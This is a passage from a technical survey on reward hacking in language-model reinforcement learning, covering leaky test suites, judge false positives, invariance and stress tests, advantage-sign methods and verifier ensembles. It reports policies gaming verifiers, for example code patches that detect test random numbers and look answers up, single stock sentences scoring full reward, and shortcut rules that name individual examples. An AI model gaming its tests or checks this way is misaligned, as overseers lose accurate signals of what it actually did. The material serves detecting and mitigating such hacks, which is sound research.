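Leakiness measured before training predicted well where false positives would earn reward. The rank correlation across tasks was 0.80 (1 would mean identical orderings), and 0.81 and 0.70 for two other models. On tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The false positives were concentrated enough that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of them, based on a calculation from the training logs. The study did not carry out the repairs.

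Training on the leaky tests raised the reward by 8.37 points compared with the stricter tests, but the two policies scored only 0.20 points apart on held-out problems. The data are compatible with the leak causing a loss of up to about 0.75 points, half the preregistered acceptable margin. The difference was small partly because some of the false positives were not really wrong. Of all 2,821 false positives, only about 48% contained confirmed bugs, and many of the others failed because of faults in the additional tests.

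The group comparison also limited the damage, because a wrong program that passes gets no more advantage than a correct one in the same group. False positives received all the positive advantage in only about 12% of the groups with any accepted program.

The false positives had no common trigger. In the largest persistent source of them, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different. A gap in one task's tests helps only with that task, so the policy had no general trick to learn, unlike in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, where the word "python" earned a reward on every problem. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and false positives stayed at about 15% of rewarded attempts throughout training. Longer runs of 800 steps with the two other models showed no increase either, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest rise.

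This is good evidence that ordinary gaps in tests can be fairly harmless when small models are trained on short problems. It doesn't cover a policy that can recognise when it is being tested and write code for the test alone. Rajan found such patches in the public training data, including one that detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table.

### Repairing the tests

One way to repair a verifier is to have a language model write a new test that blocks each known exploit. Rajan found that the reference fix failed 61.9% of these tests. Adding the failed tests to the reward would have made it reject correct fixes instead of accepting exploits, so the repair program discards any test that the reference fix fails.

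The program then used a judge to decide whether each remaining test blocked the exploit, and this step was unreliable too. Across four versions of the procedure, 61 of the judge's findings that a test worked could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of them were wrong. Rajan's first version had reported repairs to 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat. In the revised analysis, only eight of the 11 tasks were hackable, and the $3.60 run had repaired two. A software error had directed most of that run's tests at the wrong exploits, but a $5.57 run without the error did no better. The judge counted seven repairs in the second run, and running the tests confirmed one.

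Rajan's later procedure counts a repair only if the new test, when run, passes on the reference and fails on the exploit. It produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the public training set. In a second set, it found nine wrong fixes among 384 rewarded attempts and produced a working test for each, and the whole audit cost $2.51. The low price makes it practical to screen environments before training, as Xiaomi did for its MiMo-V2.6 model.

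Blocking known exploits does not make a task safe against others. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, with one attempt per task in each of two settings, and still found exploits for 23 of them.

### Predicting which faults the policy will find

Developers who cannot fix every fault in a verifier need to know which ones matter most, and the overall error rate does not show this, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to grade math answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. When they used it as the judge in training, the policy began after about 450 iterations to earn high rewards with single symbols and meaningless text. The policy did not hack the original model when that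 model was the judge, even though it was less accurate.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such cases by combining two measurements that developers can make before training:

exposure = (share of the policy's outputs that use a pattern) × (share of those outputs that the judge wrongly accepts)

The expected number of undeserved rewards a pattern receives per training step is the number of attempts, times the fraction of outputs that contain the pattern, times the fraction of those that the judge wrongly rewards. With 256 attempts per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of outputs and is wrongly rewarded 60% of the time receives about three undeserved rewards. A pattern that is wrongly rewarded 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of outputs receives about 0.7, so training should reinforce the first pattern sooner.

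To test whether exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems against seven judges. The policy almost never produced the 14 patterns of interest, such as empty symbols and stock openings, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce each one at a chosen rate. The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. In six further runs with two planted patterns, the one with higher exposure was always exploited first, matching predictions the researchers had recorded before training.

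Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. A hack on a hard problem is often the only rewarded attempt in its group, so it receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would on easy problems. The same judge may therefore be safe with one set of prompts and exploitable with another. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers planted the patterns, so it does not show how well the method works for hacks a policy has yet to invent.

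Direct sampling also requires many samples when exploits are very rare. If a policy exploits a verifier once in a million attempts, a few thousand samples will probably contain no example. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such probabilities early in training with importance sampling. This method draws samples from a process that produces the rare event more often, then weights each sample to correct for the difference.

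The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to exploit faulty code verifiers and collected the openings of its reasoning. They then had the original model continue from those openings. Each successful exploit counted in proportion to

weight = (probability of the opening under the original model) / (probability of the opening under the copy)

The average of these weights, with failures counted as zero, estimates how often the original model would exploit the verifier unprompted.

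The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate was 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code, while the copied openings mainly covered deliberate exploitation. The estimated and measured rates came closer only when exploits were common enough to count directly.

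The trend in the estimates was much more informative. The researchers used its slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. With the earliest cut-off, types that later exceeded 10% ranked above types that didn't in 90% of pairs, and with a slightly later cut-off the ranking was perfect. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that stayed at or below 10% came from a model that had not trained on exploits. The other model learned to exploit from supervised examples rather than from reinforcement learning. EleutherAI itself considers the prediction task too easy. EleutherAI's earlier post, *Investigating reward hacking*, reports that eliciting hacks through reinforcement learning was harder than expected.

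### When the policy's outputs change

All these tests use a fixed set of outputs, or the policy's outputs at one moment, but training changes the outputs that the verifier has to grade. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's. Their comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, but training can also make a policy's mistakes more convincing.

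*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a judge's errors during training on medical questions, where the judge checked answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% in the same study. With a stronger judge, benchmark performance kept improving until training ended.

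Exposure also changes during training. Once most responses in a group use one hack, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second hack with a higher false-positive rate overtook the first, although its exposure before training had been low. The initial measurement predicted which hack came first but not which one the policy ended up using.

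A policy may also produce outputs that the test designers did not anticipate. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tests its verifier on altered versions of reference actions, some still valid and some not. When an early version of this verifier served as the reward, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which led the language model inside the verifier to accept failed attempts. An additional check on output style stopped this, but the need for it became clear only during training.

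## Consistency checks on a single episode

Tests run before training cannot cover everything the policy will later produce, so some audits test the verifier again on each new episode. They change the episode in a way that should have a known effect on the reward, then compare the scores of the original and changed versions.

### Comparing two scores

Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, and let T be a transformation, such as rewording the answer. If T leaves the quality of the answer alone, a sound verifier should give

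r(x, T(y)) ≈ r(x, y)

An invariance test applies a change T that preserves the quality of an answer y to a prompt x, and checks that the reward r(x, T(y)) stays about the same as r(x, y). A sensitivity test uses a T that damages the answer, for example by inserting a false assumption, and checks that the reward is clearly lower. An auditor needs both, because a verifier that gives every answer 0.8 passes every invariance test but fails every sensitivity test.

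Suppose a reward model scores four attempts at a prompt 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50. The mean is 0.60, so the first attempt has an advantage of +0.20 (before any rescaling) and training makes it more likely. The auditor then rewords all four attempts. The first attempt's score drops to 0.40 and the other scores stay the same, so the mean falls to 0.50 and the first attempt's advantage becomes −0.10. Training on these new scores would make that attempt less likely.

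One basic weakness of invariance tests is that a verifier passes if it makes the same mistake on both versions. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates harmless rewording with a short and a wordy version of the same algebra step. Presumably by accident, both versions start from 8x = 12 and conclude that x = 3, when x is 1.5. A reward model that gives both the same high score passes the test, even though both scores are wrong.

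The other weakness is that a transformation can change more than the auditor intended. Deleting "probably" turns a cautious claim into a confident one, and reordering sentences can break an argument, so a change in score would be justified.

### Rewording the answer

Tiwari and colleagues studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. They first had GPT-4o reword, lengthen, shorten and reorder existing solutions. Two open 7-billion-parameter models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen, passed easily. Their average scores changed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

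The same models did worse on sensitivity. Inserting an unjustified assumption lowered the Qwen model's average score by 0.78 but the Skywork model's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's average by 0.07 and the Skywork model's by 0.20, so most of the score did not depend on what the problem asked.

The researchers then trained a small policy on problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. On new problems from AIME 2025, the average reward was 0.246 for the original policy and 0.641 for the trained one, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average reward to 0.472, which erased 0.169, or 43%, of that gain.

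The 43% figure assumes that rewording would not have lowered the original policy's scores too. The earlier tests support this for the 7-billion-parameter models, but they did not include the smaller model used here. The remaining 57% is more worrying for an auditor because the test did not detect a problem with it, yet the policy solved almost none of its training problems, so most of that gain was probably undeserved as well.

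A policy trained against the Qwen reward model learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. This earned a reward of 1.0 with 0% accuracy, because the reward model penalises wrong steps and the sentence contains none. Rewording the sentence would probably not expose the hack, since the new version would contain no wrong steps either. Pairing the same sentence with a different question is a better test. The sentence suits any question equally well, so its score should stay suspiciously high.

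The Qwen model had also resisted a direct attack, in which the researchers searched for up to 100 tokens that would raise its score on flawed solutions. The same attack raised the small Skywork model's score from 0.24 to 0.95. Passing either kind of test before training therefore did not protect a reward model from a policy trained against it.

Sensitivity failures are common in general-purpose reward models too. *HARVE* (2026) pairs good answers with hacked ones and checks which one a reward model scores higher. Eight open models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. On pairs that test the removal of hedging, one model scored the good answer higher only 21.4% of the time.

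### Changing the order or the problem

An even simpler test for a judge that compares two answers is to swap their positions. Suppose it prefers answer A with probability 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The answers have not changed, so the difference of 0.4 comes from position. Averaging over both orders can remove that effect from the reward, and is one step in calibrating a judge. This test cannot reveal a bias towards length, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer picks it in either position.

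Isomorphic verification, the stricter check in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tests the same answer on a changed version of the problem. In the paper's puzzles, the model must give a rule for identifying eastbound trains. In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, and train1 has a blue car and is not eastbound. A proper answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The shortcut "train0 is eastbound" also labels both trains correctly.

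The ordinary verifier checks only the labels, so it gives both answers a score of 1. The auditor then renames the trains t1 and t2, leaves their colours unchanged, and runs the same answers on the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still scores 1, but the shortcut scores 0 because no train is called train0 any more. Renaming the trains cannot change the logic of the puzzle, and the check needs no second model or new output from the policy.

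The check also catches shortcuts that look like rules. GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule about cars, but it worked by listing individual cars by name. Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts and GPT-5 nano took 368, 184 of them on the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning effort and more than 80 at its highest.

The paper links shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because the models it lists as trained without this method took none. The comparison is loose, since the training methods of the OpenAI models are presumed, and two OLMo models trained with verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts. The controlled experiment is stronger evidence. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model were trained for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the isomorphic verifier, with a maximum reward of 10. The two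 scores stayed together in the isomorphic run, but in the ordinary run they separated around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart.

This is one of only seven studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. The defence is narrow because renaming only invalidates answers that depend on names. An answer that describes each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and lengths would still pass, even though it generalises no better than a list. Other tasks need their own transformations, and no one can guarantee an exact equivalent for an essay or a medical answer.

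### The Evaluator Stress Test

For open-ended writing, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, try to separate the reward that an output earns through its format from the reward it earns through its content. Their Evaluator Stress Test has four steps:

1. The auditor creates five variants with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. Length stays within 5% of the original.
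2. It creates five more variants that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information.
3. The judge scores all ten. Format sensitivity, F, is the original score minus the average score of the format variants. Content sensitivity, C, is the same difference for the content variants.
4. The auditor computes G = F / (F + C + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and flags the output if G exceeds a threshold τ, usually 0.6.

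In one example, a judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so G was about 0.35 and the summary passed. A repetitive answer full of headers and bullet points got 8.2 from the judge and 5.1 from people. Its F was 0.31 and C was −0.12, so G was about 1.6.

That value contradicts the paper's statement that G lies between 0 and 1. G falls outside that range whenever the two sensitivities have opposite signs. If C had been −0.35 instead of −0.12, G would have been negative and the test would have passed a worse case of the same hack. The ratio is also unstable when both sensitivities are small. With F at 0.02 and C at 0.005, G is 0.8, and the test flags the output even though its score barely depends on format.

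A deeper problem with content sensitivity (C) is that it seems to measure the judge's reaction to wording more than its reaction to quality. Akter and colleagues define it as the response to a change in content quality, but they create the variants by paraphrasing and discard any that change the meaning, so the variants should not lower a fair score.

**The theorem.** The paper also offers a guarantee. Let J(y) be the judge's score and H(y) the true quality on the same scale. The theorem assumes that a valid variant almost always changes true quality by at most δ, and that the automatic check of meaning misclassifies at most a share β of variants. If G exceeds τ, it concludes that

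E[J(y) − H(y)] ≥ τ/(1 − τ) · C − δ − β · M

where M is the largest change in score that any variant causes. The proof starts from the fact that G > τ implies F > τ/(1 − τ) · C. Reformatting hardly changes true quality, so it treats the drop F as reward that the output did not deserve.

That last step also assumes that the judge does not underrate the reformatted version. Suppose an answer in plain paragraphs has a true quality of 0.8 and the judge correctly gives it 0.8, but the judge is biased against bullet points and gives the reformatted version 0.5. F is then 0.3. If C is 0.1, G is 0.75 and the theorem implies an overestimate of at least 0.15, even with a perfect check of meaning. The true overestimate is zero, so the test has detected a real bias in the judge but wrongly flagged the original answer as overrated.

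Even if the missing assumption is added, the guarantee is weak. At τ = 0.6, with δ at its stated limit of 0.15, it is uninformative unless C exceeds 0.10. For the paper's example of a hack, the guaranteed lower bound on the overestimate is only −0.33.

The paper's headline figures for language models are 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, so about a quarter of the outputs the auditor flagged were not hacks, and it missed about a fifth of the hacks. These figures match only one of the paper's conditions, summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge. Across all 1,200 human-labelled outputs, the appendix reports 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall.

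All of these numbers describe the stress test combined with two other detectors, one that tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores and one that looks for invalid reasoning. Removing the stress test lowers F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall in games and simulated robots, but its appendix describes six detectors for those tasks, and none of them alters an episode and scores it again. Several compare the reward with a known true objective, which an auditor usually doesn't have.

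On its own, the stress test mainly catches hacks that depend on format, with a recall of 76.4%. It caught far fewer of the hacks that earn their reward in any format: 14.2% of confident fabrications, 11.7% of answers that flattered the user's opinion and 18.3% of invented citations. When the researchers trained models to keep hacking while staying stable under the test, precision fell to 65.9% and recall to 68.7%.

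Results also depend on whether the variants keep their meaning. In the automatic checks, 94.2% of format variants and 91.7% of content variants passed, and people agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of a sample. When a format variant failed the checks, the share of honest outputs flagged rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. Most failures came from summaries that heavily compressed a long text.

In runs with ten checkpoints, the combined system raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. This lead time is poor evidence for the stress test itself, because the alarms described in detail came from the correlation tracker. Those alarms also came at checkpoints 3 and 4, although the published protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms then.

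The variants take about 0.8 seconds per output, and the whole system adds 2.1% to training time when it audits only samples at checkpoints. Auditing every reward would require ten extra judgements per episode, as well as writing the variants. In a trial where alarms triggered format penalties or a change of judge, people preferred the model's output in 60.4% of comparisons, up from 52.1%. Extra computation without the detector raised the share to 54.2%. This is some evidence that acting on alarms improves the policy, though this result, too, is for the combined system.

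### Advantage-sign robustness

An auditor can also alter the reward model while keeping the answer fixed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign of an attempt's advantage, which would also reverse the direction of the update.

Many reward models turn a text into a list of numbers, h, and compute the score as a weighted sum of them. The advantage of attempt j is then the same weighted sum applied to hⱼ − h̄, where h̄ is the group's average list. Changing the weights by a distance d can move the advantage by at most d times the length of hⱼ − h̄. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is therefore

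radiusⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

Suppose two attempts both have an advantage of +0.2, but the first is at a distance of 4 from the group average and the second at a distance of 1. Their radii (advantage divided by distance) are 0.05 and 0.2. The SignCert-PO method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of error the developer wants to guard against. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are −1 and 0.5. Training now discourages the first attempt and still encourages the second, but only half as strongly as before.

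SignCert-PO is therefore more aggressive than discounting doubtful rewards. It sets ε from the radii in each batch, and at one setting in the experiments it reverses the update for 40% of attempts.

The experiments used a larger model as a stand-in for true quality and trained a smaller reward model on its preferences. In summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, ordinary training produced summaries that beat human-written ones 21.0% of the time, and SignCert-PO raised this to 60.0%. SignCert-PO had the best result in five of six settings. In the sixth, it scored 66.0%, about level with ordinary training, while another method, which changes how the reward model is trained, reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO added negligible computing time.

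The radius comes entirely from the verifier under audit, so it helps only if fragile judgements are wrong more often than stable ones. In these experiments they were, since the verifier agreed with the larger model more often on attempts with a larger radius. But a reward model that strongly and consistently overrates long answers would give them a large radius, and the method would barely reduce their reward. The method also failed to prevent collapse when the KL penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the larger model's verdicts, which a developer without a trusted measure of quality could not do. The method also can't be used on a verifier that only runs tests, because it has no model weights to perturb.

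### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, test an experience by predicting what the agent would become if it learned from it. Their method is for agents that store each transition, meaning one action with its reward and the resulting state, and learn from the stored collection repeatedly. When a new transition brings an unexpected reward, the method does the following:

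1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. It scores both with the original agent's current estimate of future reward, which it freezes during the comparison. The estimate adds up predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps, then adds the predicted value of the final state.
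4. It stores the transition if the policy trained with it scores at least as well as the other, and otherwise discards it.

In one test environment, an agent is supposed to push a box up, but a faulty cell gives +5 reward whenever the agent steps on it, and the behavior that collects the most reward moves the box down. An agent that already values pushing the box up predicts that learning from the +5 would lead to a policy it currently rates as worse, so it discards the experience. In a version where collecting the +5 doesn't interfere with the task, the method accepts every transition.

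If the agent's estimate is within ε of the true return for both policies, accepting a transition lowers the true return by at most 2ε, because the errors in the two estimates can add together. For the same reason, the method never discards a transition that would improve the true return by more than 2ε. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could still accumulate over many accepted transitions.

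In four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to hack. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Comparing the policy before and after a single update was unreliable, because by the time one update visibly changed the policy, the agent already estimated the hack to be better. Replacing the rewards of rejected transitions with penalties worked less well than discarding them, because the stored penalties deterred both copies from hacking and there was little left for the comparison to detect.

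The method depends on starting data that contain no hacks. Without such data, it did no better than the ordinary agent. A simpler method, which freezes a reward model trained on those data and doesn't compare policies, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection therefore came from the clean data, although the simpler method failed badly where the frozen model contained errors.

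If the starting estimate already assigns a high value to a hack, the method accepts the hack. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing agent that has learned to value collecting boosts, so it circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. In another task, a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered to the agent, and the method worked only when the simulation used for scoring tracked which plants had actually been watered. The researchers did not test language models, for which training two copies at every surprising reward would take far more compute.

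## Using several verifiers: ensembles, disagreement and debate

A consistency check gives the same verifier an altered version of an episode, so it misses any mistake the verifier makes on both versions. A different verifier may not make that mistake. Developers can therefore score each episode with several verifiers, called an ensemble, and use a fixed rule to combine the scores into one reward. They can also treat disagreement among the verifiers as a warning, or have another model argue against the answer before a judge decides. An ensemble helps less when its verifiers make more of the same mistakes.

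### Combining the scores

Suppose m reward models give an answer the scores r₁ to rₘ. The simplest rule averages them:

mean = (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m

The worst-case rule takes the lowest score:

worst case = min(r₁, …, rₘ)

A compromise starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty for spread. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, use the variance of the scores, multiplied by a constant λ:

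penalised mean = mean − λ · variance

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) subtract the standard deviation instead, and also try the median. The table applies the rules, with λ = 0.5, to three invented answers. The suspicious answer and the shared hack are both worthless, but only one of the five reward models overrates the suspicious answer.

| | Suspicious answer | Ordinary answer | Shared hack |
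|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 5.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 |
| Mean | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Worst case | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| Penalised mean | −0.05 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| Median | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Under the mean, one large error is enough to rank the suspicious answer above the ordinary one. The other three rules rank the ordinary answer higher. None of the rules helps with the shared hack, because the scores contain no sign that anything is wrong.

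The worst-case rule and the median also need scores on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so it may add any constant to all its scores for that prompt. If one model's constant is far below the others', its score is the minimum for every answer, and the worst-case rule ignores the other models. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a training term that pushes the two scores in each compared pair towards summing to zero.

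### Reward-model ensembles in training

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation that used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained five much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. The five differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in the order of the training data. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

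They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the ensemble in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They used values of n up to 12,500. The second was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy itself.

In best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 75% over the average for a single reward model. The true score still fell at large enough n when the ensemble used the mean of its members' scores, but not when it used the worst case or the penalised mean. In PPO, these two conservative rules reduced reward hacking but prevented it only with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also limited real improvement.

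A KL penalty may not prevent the reward hacking that remains when several verifiers are used. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against a single language-model judge and found similar hacking at every penalty weight up to 0.1.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of simulated ones and studied where useful diversity comes from. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

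The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about outputs that one of them had selected for a high score. In two of the three tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining seed tended to overrate its choices too, while models from other pretraining runs scored those choices much lower. Fine-tuning probably changes how a model uses its features more than which features it has, so five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share many weaknesses.

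Using an ensemble improved results modestly. When a single reward model chose among summaries of Reddit posts, its choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five. Coste and colleagues had used the weaker kind of ensemble, with all five members built from one pretrained model.

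The two studies also differ on which rule to use. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between rules. The mean was usually the best or close to it, although conservative rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on the summaries. Conservative rules may help most when the individual members are noisy, as they were in the simulation with flipped labels.

Some hacks got past every member of the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled their length and copied longer passages from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries and left out numbers, which avoids false statements. The researchers suggest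 that reinforcement learning moved the outputs so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

The evaluator can also share the ensemble's errors. The larger reward model, which was trained on the preference data, detected less hacking in these policies than a separate language model that was not.

An ensemble has to run every member on every episode, so later work has mostly tried to get the benefits with less compute. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) copies parts of a network into eight "experts", trains them on preferences, and merges their parameters into one reward model. In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged versions that used more experts in training generally achieved higher reference scores than four-model ensembles using the mean, worst-case and penalised rules. They also beat a method that averages the parameters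 of separately trained reward models. However, the reference scores still fell after their peak. They also came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and this kind of evaluator missed some hacking in the earlier study.

### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these results by splitting each judge's error in two. In the simplest version of their model,

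score from judge j = true quality + c + uⱼ

Here c is the error that all judges share on this answer, and uⱼ is judge j's individual error. If the individual errors are independent and equally variable, averaging m judges gives

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / m

expected disagreement = (m − 1)/m · Var(u)

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. Averaging the scores reduces the judges' individual errors but not the error they all share, and disagreement depends only on the individual errors.

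We can plot two judges' errors as a point, with one judge's error on each axis. A shared error moves the point along the diagonal, which changes the average score but creates no disagreement. Movement at right angles to the diagonal raises one score as much as it lowers the other, so the judges disagree but the average stays the same.

Suppose there are two panels of five judges. In the first, the judges share an error with a variance of 1, and their individual errors have a variance of 0.1. Their average has an error variance of 1.02, and their expected disagreement is 0.08. In the second, the judges share no error and their individual errors have a variance of 1, so their average has an error variance of 0.2 and their expected disagreement is 0.8. The second panel disagrees ten times as much as the first, but its average has about a fifth of the error variance.

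Disagreement can also raise false alarms. If one judge scores every answer to a prompt lower than the other judges do, by the same amount, the judges disagree on every answer, but all the answers' average scores fall equally. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers or their advantages in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean.

The general limit on verifier feedback applies here too, because raising an answer's true quality and lowering c by the same amount leaves every score unchanged.

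Disagreement between verifiers is still a reasonable ground for suspicion, but their agreement is weak evidence that a reward was deserved. Gupta and Joshi report that answers on which verifiers disagreed were mostly incorrect, which fits the tendency of language-model judges to accept too many answers. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models disagreed more about how to rank outputs as reinforcement learning adapted the policy to its reward.

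### How many independent judges a panel contains

Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two judges, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If the judges' errors are equally variable, then

effective number of judges = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The average of m judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ has the same error variance as the average of m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two. Adding judges cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 here.

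In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, where a judge must pick the better of two answers, the correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44, which made the nine judges equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the equivalent was 2.18 votes. The correct label in that task was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but RewardBench has fixed correct answers and the result there was almost the same.

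On the sentence task, the nine judges were unanimous on about a third of the items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, with the same individual accuracy, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. An auditor who treats a unanimous verdict as near-certain would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of error.

Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent correlated errors. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated of all. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

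Weighting the votes helped little. Kohli measured the gap between each panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges of the same quality would have achieved, and the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of it. On RewardBench, the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, while a majority vote of nine judges was right 92.7% of the time. But a developer without labels can't tell which judge is best, and using a panel at least avoids relying on a single bad one.

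### Choosing the best of many answers

A small error in the panel's average score matters more when optimization selects for it. Suppose an algorithm samples K answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. That answer may be good, but it may also have been chosen because its score happened to have a large positive error. The largest positive error among the answers is likely to grow as K increases.

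Afrin and Shihab bound this effect. Let s be the standard deviation of the panel's average error, and assume that very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. Leaving aside any constant that affects all answers to the prompt equally,

expected overstatement of the chosen answer ≤ s · √(2 log K)

Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly, from about 2.4s for the best of 16 answers to about 3.3s for the best of 256. The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best answer available, is at most twice this bound.

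The bound also shows how much correlated judges help. Nine correlated judges that are equivalent to two independent ones reduce s by a factor of about 1.4. By this measure, choosing among about 250 answers with the panel is as risky as choosing among 16 with one judge. Nine independent judges would allow a choice among almost 70 billion answers at the same risk.

This upper limit applies to a search whose errors stay within the assumed range. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy in response to earlier scores, which can move it towards outputs where the errors fall outside that range. Afrin and Shihab exclude that case from their guarantee.

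### Two outside anchors

To use the bound, an auditor has to estimate s, which requires an outside measure of each answer's quality. Afrin and Shihab call this measure an anchor. A single anchor is enough only if it is perfect. If it underrates an answer by one point, every judge appears to overrate that answer by one point, which looks exactly like a shared error. A noisy anchor therefore makes the panel look worse than it is.

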